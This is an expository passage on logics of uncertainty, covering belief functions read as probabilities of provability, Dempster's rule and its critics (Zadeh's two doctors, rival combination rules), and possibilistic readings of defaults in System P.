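Bel(φ) is P(□φ), the probability that the agent believes φ. By the rules of probability, P(□φ or □ψ) = P(□φ) + P(□ψ) − P(□φ and □ψ). Believing φ and believing ψ is the same as believing "φ and ψ", so the right-hand side equals Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) − Bel(φ and ψ). An agent who believes φ or believes ψ also believes "φ or ψ", so Bel(φ or ψ) is at least as high as the left-hand side. Therefore Bel(φ or ψ) ≥ Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) − Bel(φ and ψ), and the same argument works for longer lists of sentences.

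This is an inequality rather than an equation because an agent can believe a disjunction without believing either part. For flu and a cold, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5, but the belief in "flu or cold" is 0.8. The difference of 0.3 is the probability of the epistemic state {F, C}, in which the physician believes "flu or cold" but neither "flu" nor "cold".

We can also recover the masses from Bel, working from smaller sets to larger ones. The mass of a single state is the belief in it. The mass of a larger set E is Bel(E) minus the masses of all smaller sets inside E. For example, m({F, C}) = 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3.

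We have to check that no mass is negative. If E has at least two states, it is the union of the sets formed by removing one of its states. For these sets, the right-hand side of the inequality is the total mass of the proper subsets of E. Bel(E) is at least this total, so m(E) is at least 0. The masses add up to 1 because the certain proposition has belief 1. Let the probability of a MEL formula be the total mass of the epistemic states in which it is true. This is a probability on MEL formulas, and it gives □φ the value Bel(φ).

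The inequalities for more than two propositions are necessary. The lower bounds of 0 for each illness and 0.5 for each pair satisfy every inequality for two propositions, but no mass function fits them. The inequality for three propositions, applied to the three pairs, requires the certain proposition to have a belief of at least 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1.

### What else gets a probability

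The probability P covers every MEL formula, including those that are not of the form □φ. For the physician, it gives these values:

| MEL formula | Focal sets in which it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| □flu | {F} | 0.5 |
| □flu or □¬flu | {F} | 0.5 |
| ◇flu and ◇¬flu | {F, C}, {F, C, A} | 0.5 |
| □¬allergy | {F}, {F, C} | 0.8 |
| □(flu or cold) and ◇flu and ◇cold | {F, C} | 0.3 |
| □(flu or not flu) | all three | 1 |

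The second row is the probability that the physician knows whether the patient has flu. It is the sum of her degrees of belief in flu and in its negation, 0.5 + 0, because she cannot believe both. Belief amounts to knowledge here because we assumed that reliable evidence is never wrong. The third row is the probability that she does not know, which equals the plausibility of flu minus the belief in flu. The fifth formula is true only in the epistemic state {F, C}. It means that "flu or cold" is all the physician believes, so its probability is the mass of {F, C}.

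### A logic for belief functions

Dubois and colleagues turn the theorem into a logic called FB(MEL, Ł). It places Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic on top of MEL, as Hájek, Godo and Esteva placed it on top of ordinary logic to reason about probability. For any MEL formula Φ, the formula PΦ means "Φ is probable". Its degree of truth for a given belief function is the total mass of the epistemic states in which Φ is true. Bφ is short for P□φ, so its degree is Bel(φ).

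The outer connectives combine these degrees. For the physician, B(flu or cold) → B(flu) has degree 1 − (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.7, whereas it had degree 0.5 in Gödel logic.

The axioms are those of MEL, those of Łukasiewicz logic, and the axioms for probability from Hájek's logic, applied to MEL formulas. We don't need special axioms for belief functions, because their infinite series of inequalities follows from these axioms. For example, MEL proves "if □φ or □ψ, then □(φ or ψ)". This theorem has probability 1, so the probability axioms give P(□φ or □ψ) → B(φ or ψ).

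By the completeness theorem, a conclusion is provable from finitely many premises exactly when it has degree 1 for every belief function that gives all the premises degree 1. The proof replaces each PΦ with a new atomic sentence of Łukasiewicz logic and turns the probability axioms into extra premises. There are infinitely many of these, but MEL has only finitely many formulas up to equivalence. With three states, for instance, there are seven epistemic states and so 2⁷ = 128 non-equivalent formulas. Using one representative of each makes the set of premises finite, and Łukasiewicz logic is complete for finite sets of premises. Therefore, if the conclusion isn't provable, some assignment of degrees satisfies all the premises but not the conclusion. These degrees form a probability on MEL formulas, which gives a belief function by the theorem above.

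The restriction to finitely many premises matters once formulas can mention numbers. Dubois and colleagues add a constant for every rational degree, so a formula can express "the belief in φ is at least 0.6". Suppose the premises are that the belief in φ is at least 1/2, at least 2/3, at least 3/4 and so on. Together they imply that this belief is 1, but a proof can use only finitely many of them.

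With the constants, the logic proves that if Bel(φ) is at least r and Bel(φ → ψ) is at least s, then Bel(ψ) is at least r + s − 1. Dubois and colleagues call it far from obvious that the logic can always derive the best lower bound from a list of such premises. Their completeness theorem seems to show that it can, in principle. The best bound is the solution of a linear program with rational coefficients, so it is rational, and the formula that states it is true for every belief function that fits the premises. The logic still lacks a practical procedure for finding the proof, comparable to resolution in possibilistic logic.

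#### Other logics of belief functions

In 2001 Godo, Hájek and Esteva built the same kind of logic on S5, which allows nested boxes and sentences without boxes. Their models assign probabilities to states and group states that the agent cannot tell apart into blocks. The physician's three blocks (the kit works, only the fever is reliable, or both fail) form such a model. □flu is true throughout the block in which the kit works and nowhere else, so it has that block's probability, 0.5. The newer logic replaces each block with an epistemic state and needs no relation between states.

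Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* that other standard modal logics would have worked in place of S5. S5 was convenient because it has only finitely many non-equivalent formulas for a finite set of atomic sentences, but this is also true of any normal modal logic if boxes are never nested.

Alessandro Saffiotti's belief function logic of 1992 attaches two numbers to a first-order sentence, one for the belief in it and one for the belief in its negation. The physician's numbers for flu would be 0.5 and 0. Claudio Sossai's logic, from 1999 and 2000, can express that the belief in an event is at least a given number, and it includes a form of Dempster's rule. Sossai and colleagues applied it to robotics. Neither system has a symbol for "believes", so neither can express "the physician knows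 whether the patient has flu". Joseph Halpern's language of linear inequalities can express more arithmetic, but it needs the infinite series of inequalities as axioms.

### Dempster's rule as joining arguments

Reading belief as provability gives Dempster's rule a simple meaning. Each piece of evidence provides a random set of axioms. To combine two independent pieces, we join one set from each and multiply their probabilities. We discard any joint sets that are contradictory and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The result, in Pearl's words, is the conditional probability of provability, given that the evidence is not contradictory.

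The physician's masses come from this rule. The kit assigns 0.5 to {F}, the fever assigns 0.6 to {F, C}, and each assigns the rest to the full set. Multiplying these gives her 0.5 on {F}, 0.3 on {F, C} and 0.2 on the full set.

Now suppose that an independent allergy test is also positive and has a 0.5 chance of working. The patient has exactly one illness, so this test cannot have worked if the kit worked or the fever was a reliable sign. The contradictory combinations have a total probability of 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.4. We divide everything else by 0.6:

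| Set | Before rescaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| {F} | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| {F, C} | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| {A} | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| {F, C, A} | 0.1 | 0.167 |

Belief in flu falls from 0.5 to 0.417, which is now the probability that the kit worked. Rescaling makes sense because the discarded combinations are impossible. Smets instead kept the 0.4 on the empty set as a measure of contradiction, and another rule moves it to the full set, which treats conflicting evidence as no evidence.

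#### The cost of combining

Dempster's rule is easy to apply to two or three pieces of evidence but hard to apply to many. Suppose there are n independent tests, each with a 0.5 chance of working, and each test that works rules out certain illnesses but never flu. The belief in flu is then the share of the 2ⁿ possible sets of working tests that together rule out every other illness. With 40 tests, there are about a trillion sets to check.

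No known shortcut avoids this in general. Computing the belief in flu amounts to counting the sets of tests that rule out every other illness, and this is #P-complete even if only two tests can rule out each illness. A #P problem asks how many solutions there are, while an NP problem asks only whether there is one. In 1990, Pekka Orponen proved that computing with Dempster's rule is #P-complete.

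Sampling is a practical alternative. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* mentions Nic Wilson's Monte Carlo methods, which estimate beliefs from random draws. A program can repeatedly draw which tests work, discard contradictory draws, and record how often the working tests prove flu in the remaining draws. With 10,000 usable draws, the standard error is at most 0.005. The method becomes slow when the evidence conflicts heavily, because the program discards most draws.

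FB(MEL, Ł) cannot express Dempster's rule, because Łukasiewicz's connectives add and subtract degrees but do not multiply them. Godo and colleagues took first steps towards including the rule in their S5 version by adding a connective for products. Dubois and colleagues consider the problem still open for their logic.

### Pearl's objection

Pearl did as much as anyone to spread the interpretation of belief as the probability that a proposition can be proved, but he doubted that this is the probability people need. An engineer testing a circuit wants the probability that a component is faulty. A belief function instead gives the probability that the component must be faulty because there is no other explanation, and relying on that number could lead her to replace the wrong parts.

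Sometimes we want the probability that something is necessary. If each of a construction project's resources might become unavailable, a manager may ask how probable it is that shortages will force a change of design. But a contradiction here means that the project cannot meet its constraints, a real possibility that Dempster's rule would wrongly discard. In diagnosis the rule is right to discard contradictions, but the probability of necessity is of little use. The only question Pearl found that suits both the rule and the probability of necessity is a retrospective one, asked years after the project ended, about how probable it is that a certain decision was forced.

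#### The sandwich

In Pearl's main example, Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Whatever is in the sandwich, Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning. But neither result of the toss proves that Paul will win, since each leaves the sandwich undetermined, so his belief in winning is 0. His belief rises to 0.5 if he learns that the sandwich is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey.

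Belief functions can violate what Pearl calls the sandwich principle, that an agent's present degree of belief should lie between the degree she would have on learning B and the degree she would have on learning not-B. An agent who acts directly on belief functions could therefore pay for information that is useless to her.

Smets rejects the principle with a counterexample. Three potential killers each choose a weapon independently, a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8. Somebody selects one of the killers, and we don't know how. A gun is certain only if all three chose guns, so the belief in a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008. Smets defends this number by imagining a selector who prefers knives and sees the weapons before selecting a killer. Pearl replies that we may know that the selection happens before the killers choose their weapons, in which case the probability of a gun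 is 0.2. He challenges Smets to express this knowledge with a belief function.

Smets would bet with pignistic probabilities, not with beliefs, which answers part of the objection. Splitting each mass equally among the states in its set gives Paul a betting probability of 0.5 before he learns anything, so he would not pay for the information. In the killers example, the betting probability depends on the betting frame. If we distinguish only gun and knife, the masses are 0.008 on {gun}, 0.512 on {knife} and 0.48 on the pair, so the betting probability of a gun is 0.248. If the states also specify the killer, it is 0.2.

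The three prisoners puzzle shows that the answer is incomplete. The first prisoner's betting probability for his own execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever of the other two the jailer names as safe. Pearl extends the puzzle to 1,000 jailers who answer separately and all name the second prisoner. Unless the third prisoner is the one to be executed, it would be a remarkable coincidence that no jailer named him. Dempster's rule still leaves the first and third prisoners with 1/2 each, because each answer rules out only the second prisoner's execution.

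In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) defend interpreting belief functions as intervals of ordinary probability. Ruspini's group and Wilson also replied that lower probabilities violate the sandwich principle too. Pearl accepts this but points out that upper and lower probabilities still satisfy a weaker principle, since we can always choose values within the intervals that satisfy the original one. No such choice exists for the first prisoner, because his value starts at exactly 1/3 and conditioning by Dempster's rule makes it exactly 1/2 after either answer.

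I think the objection succeeds against using Bel directly as a guide to action, but not against using it to measure evidence. Paul's belief of 0 would be correct if all he knew was that the coin is fair, because somebody might have chosen the sandwich after seeing the toss. But he also knows that the toss and the sandwich are independent, and his mass function omits this. With that information he can calculate an ordinary probability of 0.5, and he has no reason to use any other number when betting.

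### When the evidence contradicts itself

Dempster's rule assumes that contradictions arise only between sources. But a witness may contradict herself, and a database may contain two birthdays for the same person. In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed a logic for such information, in which a source can support a sentence, its negation, both or neither. In this logic, unlike in classical logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence, and "φ or not φ" is not always supported.

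Chunlai Zhou was the first to define belief functions over this logic, in 2013. In *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022), Bílková, Frittella and colleagues adapt Dempster's rule to it. They combine two reports by taking the conjunction and multiplying the masses, as before. No conjunction is impossible in this logic, so they discard no mass and don't rescale.

For the patient with a positive allergy test, we can write the kit's report as "flu, not a cold and not an allergy", the fever's as "flu or cold, and not an allergy", and the allergy test's as "an allergy, not flu and not a cold". The combined beliefs are then:

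| Sentence | Belief |
|---|---|
| flu | 0.5 |
| allergy | 0.5 |
| not an allergy | 0.8 |
| an allergy and not an allergy | 0.4 |

The 0.4 that Dempster's rule discarded is now the belief in a contradiction about the allergy. The belief in flu stays at 0.5, because in this version new evidence can never lower a belief. The physician can see where her evidence conflicts, which is a good reason to order another test. But if she has to treat the patient today, Dempster's rule is more useful, as long as she trusts the assumption that the patient has only one illness.

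Plausibility is no longer a single notion here. If the plausibility of an allergy is 1 minus the belief in its negation, it is 0.2, lower than the belief of 0.5. Bílková and colleagues therefore develop two logics. One gives each sentence a degree of belief and a degree of belief in its negation, and the other treats belief and plausibility as independent. They also prove that their many-valued logic of belief functions is equivalent to one that uses linear inequalities.

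The 2024 paper by Bílková and colleagues extends the link with modal logic to this setting, so belief in φ is again the probability of □φ. The proof moves every "not" inwards until it applies only to atomic sentences, then replaces each "not p" with a new atomic sentence p*. The resulting sentences contain only "and" and "or", so they are true under the same conditions in classical and Belnap–Dunn logic. The 2001 theorem of Godo and colleagues for the classical case then gives the probability, and changing each p* back into "not p" proves the result for the original sentences.

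Bílková and colleagues use this link to prove that deciding whether a formula is valid is coNP-complete in both logics, as it is in ordinary propositional logic. Reasoning in these logics starts from stated degrees of belief and does not assume that pieces of evidence are independent, so it avoids the counting that makes Dempster's rule so hard to compute.

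## What does each framework conclude from the same premises?

Probabilistic logic, Dempster's rule and possibilistic logic can give three different conclusions from the same two numbers. As in the patient's file, let p be "the patient's child has flu" and q be "the patient has flu". This time p has degree 0.8 and the rule "if p then q" has degree 0.9. The rule is false only when p is true and q is false.

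In probabilistic logic, the degrees are probabilities, and a single step of reasoning bounds P(q) between 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 and 0.9. Its exact value depends on how the 0.2 probability that p is false is divided between the state where q is true and the state where q is false.

For belief functions, each premise is a separate piece of evidence. One puts mass 0.8 on p, the other puts mass 0.9 on the rule, and each puts the rest on the set of all states. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses and intersects the sets:

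| | Rule: 0.9 | All states: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| p: 0.8 | p and q: 0.72 | p: 0.08 |
| All states: 0.2 | if p then q: 0.18 | all states: 0.02 |

Only "p and q" entails q, so Bel(q) = 0.72. None of the four sets lies inside "not q", so Pl(q) = 1.

In possibilistic logic, a conclusion is as certain as its weakest premise, so N(q) is at least 0.8. The possibility degrees give the same answer. They are 1 for "p and q", 0.1 for "p and not q", and 0.2 for each state in which p is false. The most possible state in which q is false has degree 0.2, so the necessity of q is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

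### How the premises can fail

The three lower limits for q are 0.7, 0.72 and 0.8, which are a + b − 1, ab and min(a, b) for premises with degrees a and b. All three follow from a model in which each premise has its own source. If the source works, the premise is true, and if it fails, we learn nothing from it. The evidence proves q only when both sources work, and the probability of that depends on how the failures overlap.

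| The sources fail | Both work | Only p's source works | Only the rule's source works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never at the same time | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| independently | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| together as far as possible | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalizes this. Any joint distribution that fits the two mass functions defines a way to combine them, and Dempster's rule is the choice that treats the sources as independent. The last row is the possibilistic case, because its focal sets are nested. It would apply if the same colleague told the physician both things, and that colleague was too tired to be right about anything on one day in ten and unreliable only about the child on another day in ten.

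If nothing is known about the overlap, only 0.7 is guaranteed. Probabilistic logic guarantees the same value for a slightly different reason, which is that a false p makes the rule true, so the two premises can never be false together. If 0.8 and 0.9 are probabilities, the possibilistic conclusion of 0.8 is therefore too high to be a safe lower bound. It is safe if the degrees only rank the premises, because taking a minimum requires only their order.

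The gap between the frameworks widens with the number of premises. Ten premises of degree 0.9 give the conclusion a lower bound of 0 in probabilistic logic, about 0.35 by Dempster's rule and 0.9 in possibilistic logic.

### Reading the rule as a conditional probability

A physician who says that the patient has flu in 90 per cent of cases where the child has it probably means a conditional probability. Then P(p and q) is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the states where p is false, which have a total probability of 0.2, q may again be true or false, so P(q) lies between 0.72 and 0.92. The lower limit equals the result of Dempster's rule, but here the product follows from the definition of conditional probability, so the sources need not be independent.

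The two readings differ much more when p is unlikely. If the child has measles with probability 0.01, then "if the child has measles, the patient has measles" has a probability of at least 0.99, because the child probably doesn't have measles. The conditional probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### Adding contrary evidence

Suppose that the patient has had a flu vaccination, and that this supports "not q" to degree 0.5.

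In probabilistic logic, the premises are inconsistent. The first two require P(q) to be at least 0.7, so "not q" can have a probability of at most 0.3, but the third premise gives it 0.5. More generally, at least one of the three premises is false in every state, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 1, but they add up to only 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8. The physician has to lower the degrees by at least 0.2 in total, and she can choose which ones to lower. The conflict arises partly because a probability of 0.5 for "not q" is also a probability of 0.5 for q, whereas a degree of belief of 0.5 leaves the other half uncommitted.

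Dempster's rule combines the vaccination evidence with the earlier masses. Because "p and q" contradicts "not q", the rule discards the product of their masses, 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36, and divides the remaining masses by 0.64.

| Proposition | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| not q | 0 | 0.22 |
| p | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| not p | 0 | 0.14 |

The vaccination also lowers the belief that the child has flu, because the rule connects the two.

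Possibilistic logic derives a contradiction at degree 0.5, the lowest of the three degrees. This inconsistency level is below 0.8, so the vaccination does not change q's degree of 0.8. An entry about smoking with degree 0.2 would drown again, whereas Dempster's rule would leave the belief in smoking at 0.2 if its source is independent of the others.

The two methods also respond differently as the evidence against q gets stronger. Under Dempster's rule the beliefs change gradually, and q and "not q" are equal, at 0.42 each, when the degree of "not q" reaches 0.72. Possibilistic logic keeps q at 0.8 until the degree of "not q" reaches 0.8, where it supports neither. Above 0.8 it switches to "not q" and also concludes that the child does not have flu. This sudden switch is reasonable if the degrees are a ranking, but odd if they measure amounts of evidence.

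### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published an example with a far larger conflict, and repeated it in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. A patient has exactly one of three illnesses. One doctor assigns degree 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

The doctors' diagnoses overlap only on a tumour, and the product of their degrees of belief in it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and divides 0.0001 by itself, so the belief in a tumour is 1. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, call this complete support for a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. The result would be the same if the degrees were 0.9 and 0.1.

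This result arises because the first doctor gives concussion zero mass, which rules it out with certainty, and the second does the same to meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour is left. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer for two independent pieces of evidence and equal prior probabilities. Possibilistic logic does too, because "meningitis or tumour" and "concussion or tumour" both have degree 1 and together entail a tumour at degree 1, above the inconsistency level of 0.99. In probabilistic logic, however, the doctors' numbers are incompatible.

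The answer can be sensible. If two friends each veto a different film and neither vetoes a third, they should watch the third, however little they like it. But doctors rarely mean to veto a diagnosis by leaving it out. If each doctor gives 0.98 to their own main diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the other two, Dempster's rule gives 0.497 to meningitis, 0.497 to concussion and 0.005 to a tumour.

#### What went wrong?

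Zadeh blamed normalisation, the step that discards the conflict and rescales the rest. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from 1986, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue that some sources should not be combined. They imagine a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source, where each entry is a set of possibilities. Two sources are combinable only if some table matches the proportions each source reports and the two entries in every row overlap. No such table exists for the two doctors, because "meningitis" overlaps with nothing the second doctor reports.

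Zadeh's condition holds exactly when some probability function fits the bounds of both sources. If the entries always overlap, picking a shared possibility in each row gives such a function. Conversely, given such a function, we can match the entries through the possibilities they share. The condition therefore fails for the same evidence that is inconsistent in probabilistic logic, including the vaccination evidence.

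Zadeh's restriction seems too strict for evidence from different sources. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013), also from the 1980s, replies with a model that uses conditional masses, so the restriction does not apply. For example, 99 per cent of patients with one symptom might have meningitis, and 99 per cent of patients with another might have concussion. These figures describe different groups, so they don't contradict each other, and a doctor can still ask about a patient with both symptoms.

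Another explanation is that the example ignores the chance that a doctor is mistaken. Shafer's remedy is discounting, which multiplies each mass by the probability that the source is reliable and moves the remainder to the set of all states. If each doctor is 99 per cent reliable, Dempster's rule gives 0.490 to meningitis, 0.490 to concussion and 0.015 to a tumour, and leaves 0.005 on the full set. A 1 per cent doubt is enough to change the result because neither doctor then completely rules out the other's diagnosis.

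*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting does not repair the rule, and that no theory settles beforehand whether a result deserves trust. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, support this with a case in which the conflict can be small. One doctor divides all the mass between A and "A or B", and the other divides it between "A or B", C and the full set. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, whatever the second doctor's numbers are. This is less alarming than it looks, because the first doctor has excluded C with certainty and the second has no evidence about whether the illness is A or B. The first doctor has again vetoed a possibility, and discounting that doctor slightly would give the second some influence.

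Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. Wilson (2013), in his 1993 paper *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, states a set of assumptions that only this rule satisfies, but acknowledges the common criticism that it can be hard to know what "independence" means. If the sources aren't independent, the rule can count the same evidence twice. For example, if two nurses report the result of the same flu kit, which works with probability 0.5, the belief in flu should stay at 0.5, but Dempster's rule raises it to 0.75. Thierry Denœux's 2008 cautious rule avoids this because combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged. Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane (2015), in *Combining partially independent belief functions*, estimate how independent two sources are and use this to interpolate between the cautious rule and the unnormalised version of Dempster's. The cautious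 rule requires some mass on the full set, so it cannot combine the reports of Zadeh's doctors without discounting them first.

The amount of mass that Dempster's rule discards is a poor guide to which diagnosis is correct. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, points out that a mass function can conflict with itself. If two doctors both give 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to concussion, they agree perfectly, yet the rule discards half the mass.

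### Rival rules

Other rules keep the same products but put the conflicting mass elsewhere. Smets's rule leaves it on the empty set, and Ronald Yager's 1987 rule moves it to the set of all states. Dubois and Prade's 1988 rule moves each conflicting product to the union of the two conflicting sets, assuming that at least one source is right. The table shows what each rule gives for Zadeh's doctors, with M for meningitis, C for concussion and T for a tumour. The last column applies Smets's equal split to the masses.

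| Rule | Masses | Betting probabilities of M, C, T |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | {T} 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Smets | {T} 0.0001, empty set 0.9999 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Yager | {T} 0.0001, {M, C, T} 0.9999 | 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3334 |
| Dubois and Prade | {M, C} 0.9801, {M, T} 0.0099, {C, T} 0.0099, {T} 0.0001 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 |

Smets interprets mass on the empty set as a sign that the truth may be something nobody listed, such as a fourth illness. But he rescales the other masses to get betting probabilities, so a physician who has to act still treats a tumour. Martin describes this as hiding the conflict until the end. Yager's rule keeps the conflict visible but loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely, and the tumour comes out very slightly ahead of the other illnesses.

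Dubois and Prade's rule gives the most sensible answer here. Its betting probabilities are the averages of the two doctors' numbers. This happens whenever both doctors put all their mass on single illnesses, because splitting a pair equally gives each doctor's diagnosis half of every product. Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lay in how Zadeh modelled the case. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the dst R package, develops this idea by giving each doctor a separate set of two possible diagnoses and assuming that at least one doctor is right. Dempster's rule then produces exactly the masses in the last row. *DSmT*, which presents a rival theory of evidence, replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original one open. That is true, but the modification makes explicit an assumption that most readers make anyway.

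Dempster's rule and Smets's version of it give the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, but Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule do not. Suppose two sources are certain of flu and a third is certain of a cold. Under Yager's rule, combining flu with a cold first gives total ignorance, and adding the second flu report then gives certainty of flu. Combining the two flu reports first and then adding the cold gives total ignorance. Yager solves this by storing the products and moving the conflict to the full set only once all the evidence is in. This gives ignorance in every order, but agreeing sources can then never outvote a single dissenter.

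Toshiyuki Inagaki's family of rules includes Yager's and Dempster's as special cases and has a parameter that moves between them. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing its value. Martin advises making an assumption about where the conflict comes from and then picking a rule that suits it.

#### An experiment with lights

Dezert and colleagues argue that a physical experiment refutes Dempster's rule. They designed a circuit with three lights and two branches, in which each branch's current divides in the same proportions as one doctor's opinion, 0.9 to 0.1. The first branch sends 32.5 milliamps through light A and 3.6 through light C, and the second sends the same amounts through B and C. With both branches on, A, B and C receive about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the current. These proportions match the average of the two opinions, whereas Dempster's rule assigns certainty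 to C.

The experiment shows that currents add, which nobody disputed. That would be relevant if evidence combined the same way, but it often doesn't. Positive results from two independent flu kits justified a belief of 0.75 in flu, but averaging gives only 0.5, because it can never make two agreeing sources more convincing than one.

#### Does possibility theory solve the problem?

Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, propose possibility theory as the solution. The first doctor gives meningitis a possibility of 1 and a tumour 0.01, and the second gives concussion 1 and a tumour 0.01. Bychkova et al. state that the combined possibility of a diagnosis is the minimum of its two possibilities, and report 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour.

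These figures come from taking the maximum, not from the rule, which takes the minimum. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis possibility 0, so the minimum is 0 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. Rescaling to make the highest degree 1 gives a tumour possibility 1 and the other two 0, which is Dempster's answer again. The maximum assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and gives "meningitis or concussion" a sensible necessity of 0.99. But that result comes from the assumption, and Dubois and Prade's rule for belief functions makes nearly the same assumption.

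The paper's later worked example lists the two doctors' degrees side by side without combining them. It also gives a tumour a possibility and a necessity of 0.01, which possibility theory forbids because a proposition can have positive necessity only if its possibility is 1.

The minimum rule still fails if each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a possibility of 0.01 instead of 0. All three illnesses then get 0.01, and rescaling raises them all to 1. The result is total ignorance, as with Yager's rule, which again loses the doctors' agreement about the tumour.

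### The frameworks side by side

In the table, n is the number of different degrees in a possibilistic file, and a belief is a proposition whose degree reaches a threshold.

| | Probabilistic logic | Belief functions with Dempster's rule | Possibilistic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How premises fail | in any way the logic allows | independently | together as far as possible, or the degrees only rank them |
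| Sentence with no evidence | probability anywhere from 0 to 1 | belief 0, plausibility 1 | necessity 0, possibility 1 |
| Conflicting premises | no answer until somebody changes the numbers | discards the conflict and rescales the rest | keeps only conclusions above the inconsistency level |
| Beliefs closed under conjunction | only for some probabilities and thresholds | at every threshold only if the focal sets are nested | at every threshold |
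| Computational cost | NP-complete to check consistency | #P-complete to compute a degree of belief | about log₂(n + 1) satisfiability tests for each question |

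## Can rules with exceptions be given a numerical meaning?

A physician who says that patients with flu normally have a fever doesn't take it back when she meets a flu patient without one. Neither of the earlier readings of "if ... then" fits her rule well, because a single exception makes it false as an ordinary sentence of logic, and reading it as a conditional probability requires a number that she may not have.

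A rule with exceptions is called a default, written A ⇝ B and read "normally, if A then B". In ordinary logic, adding a condition never invalidates a conclusion, but with defaults it can. Birds normally fly, but penguins do not. A logic that allows this is called nonmonotonic. In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed System P, a small set of inference rules that any reasonable nonmonotonic logic should obey.

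### The rules of System P

| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇝ A | Robins are normally robins. |
| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are equivalent, A ⇝ C gives B ⇝ C | What is normal for robins that sing is normal for singers that are robins. |
| Right weakening | If B entails C, A ⇝ B gives A ⇝ C | If robins normally fly south, they normally fly. |
| And | A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C give A ⇝ (B and C) | If robins normally sing and normally fly, they normally do both. |
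| Or | A ⇝ C and B ⇝ C give (A or B) ⇝ C | If robins normally fly and bats normally fly, animals that are robins or bats normally fly. |
| Cautious monotony | A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C give (A and B) ⇝ C | If robins normally sing and normally fly, robins that sing normally fly. |

Cautious monotony lets us add a condition to a default only if we already expected the condition to hold. A converse rule called Cut follows from the others: if robins normally sing, and singing robins normally fly, then robins normally fly.

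The standard test case has three defaults: birds normally fly, penguins are normally birds, and penguins normally don't fly. Applying cautious monotony to the two defaults about penguins gives the conclusion that penguins that are birds normally don't fly. System P also implies that birds are normally not penguins, though none of the defaults states this. The derivation uses the sentence "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly". Birds that are penguins normally satisfy it, and birds that are not penguins satisfy it trivially, so by Or, birds in general normally satisfy it. Birds also normally fly, and a bird that flies and satisfies the sentence is not a penguin.

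### Penguins as constraints on possibility

Salem Benferhat, Dubois and Prade interpret A ⇝ B as a constraint on possibility degrees:

Π(A and B) > Π(A and not B).

The most possible case of A in which B is true must be more possible than every case of A in which B is false. The three defaults become

Possibility theory can express a rule with exceptions as a constraint on a possibility measure Π, which must make the case where the rule holds more possible than the exception. "Birds fly" becomes Π(bird and flies) > Π(bird and doesn't fly), "penguins are birds" becomes Π(penguin and bird) > Π(penguin and not a bird), and "penguins don't fly" becomes Π(penguin and doesn't fly) > Π(penguin and flies).

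Many distributions satisfy all three constraints. The least committed one gives every state the highest degree it can have, and we can find it in steps. States that break no rule get degree 1. They include a flying bird that isn't a penguin, so the constraint about birds holds as long as all flightless birds get a lower degree. That leaves the two penguin rules. The remaining states that break neither of them are the flightless birds, which get the next degree down. One of these states is a penguin, so both penguin constraints hold as long as the states still left get a lower degree.

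| States | Rule broken | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| not a penguin, and either flies or isn't a bird | none | 1 |
| flightless bird, penguin or not | birds fly | 0.5 |
| penguin that is a bird and flies | penguins don't fly | 0.2 |
| penguin that isn't a bird | penguins are birds | 0.2 |

Only the order of the degrees matters, so any three decreasing numbers would do. If we learn that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, the possibility that Tweety is flightless is 0.5 and the possibility that Tweety flies is 0.2, so we conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. The constraints themselves make the rule about penguins override the rule about birds, because if all exceptions had the same degree, a flying penguin would be as possible as a flightless one.

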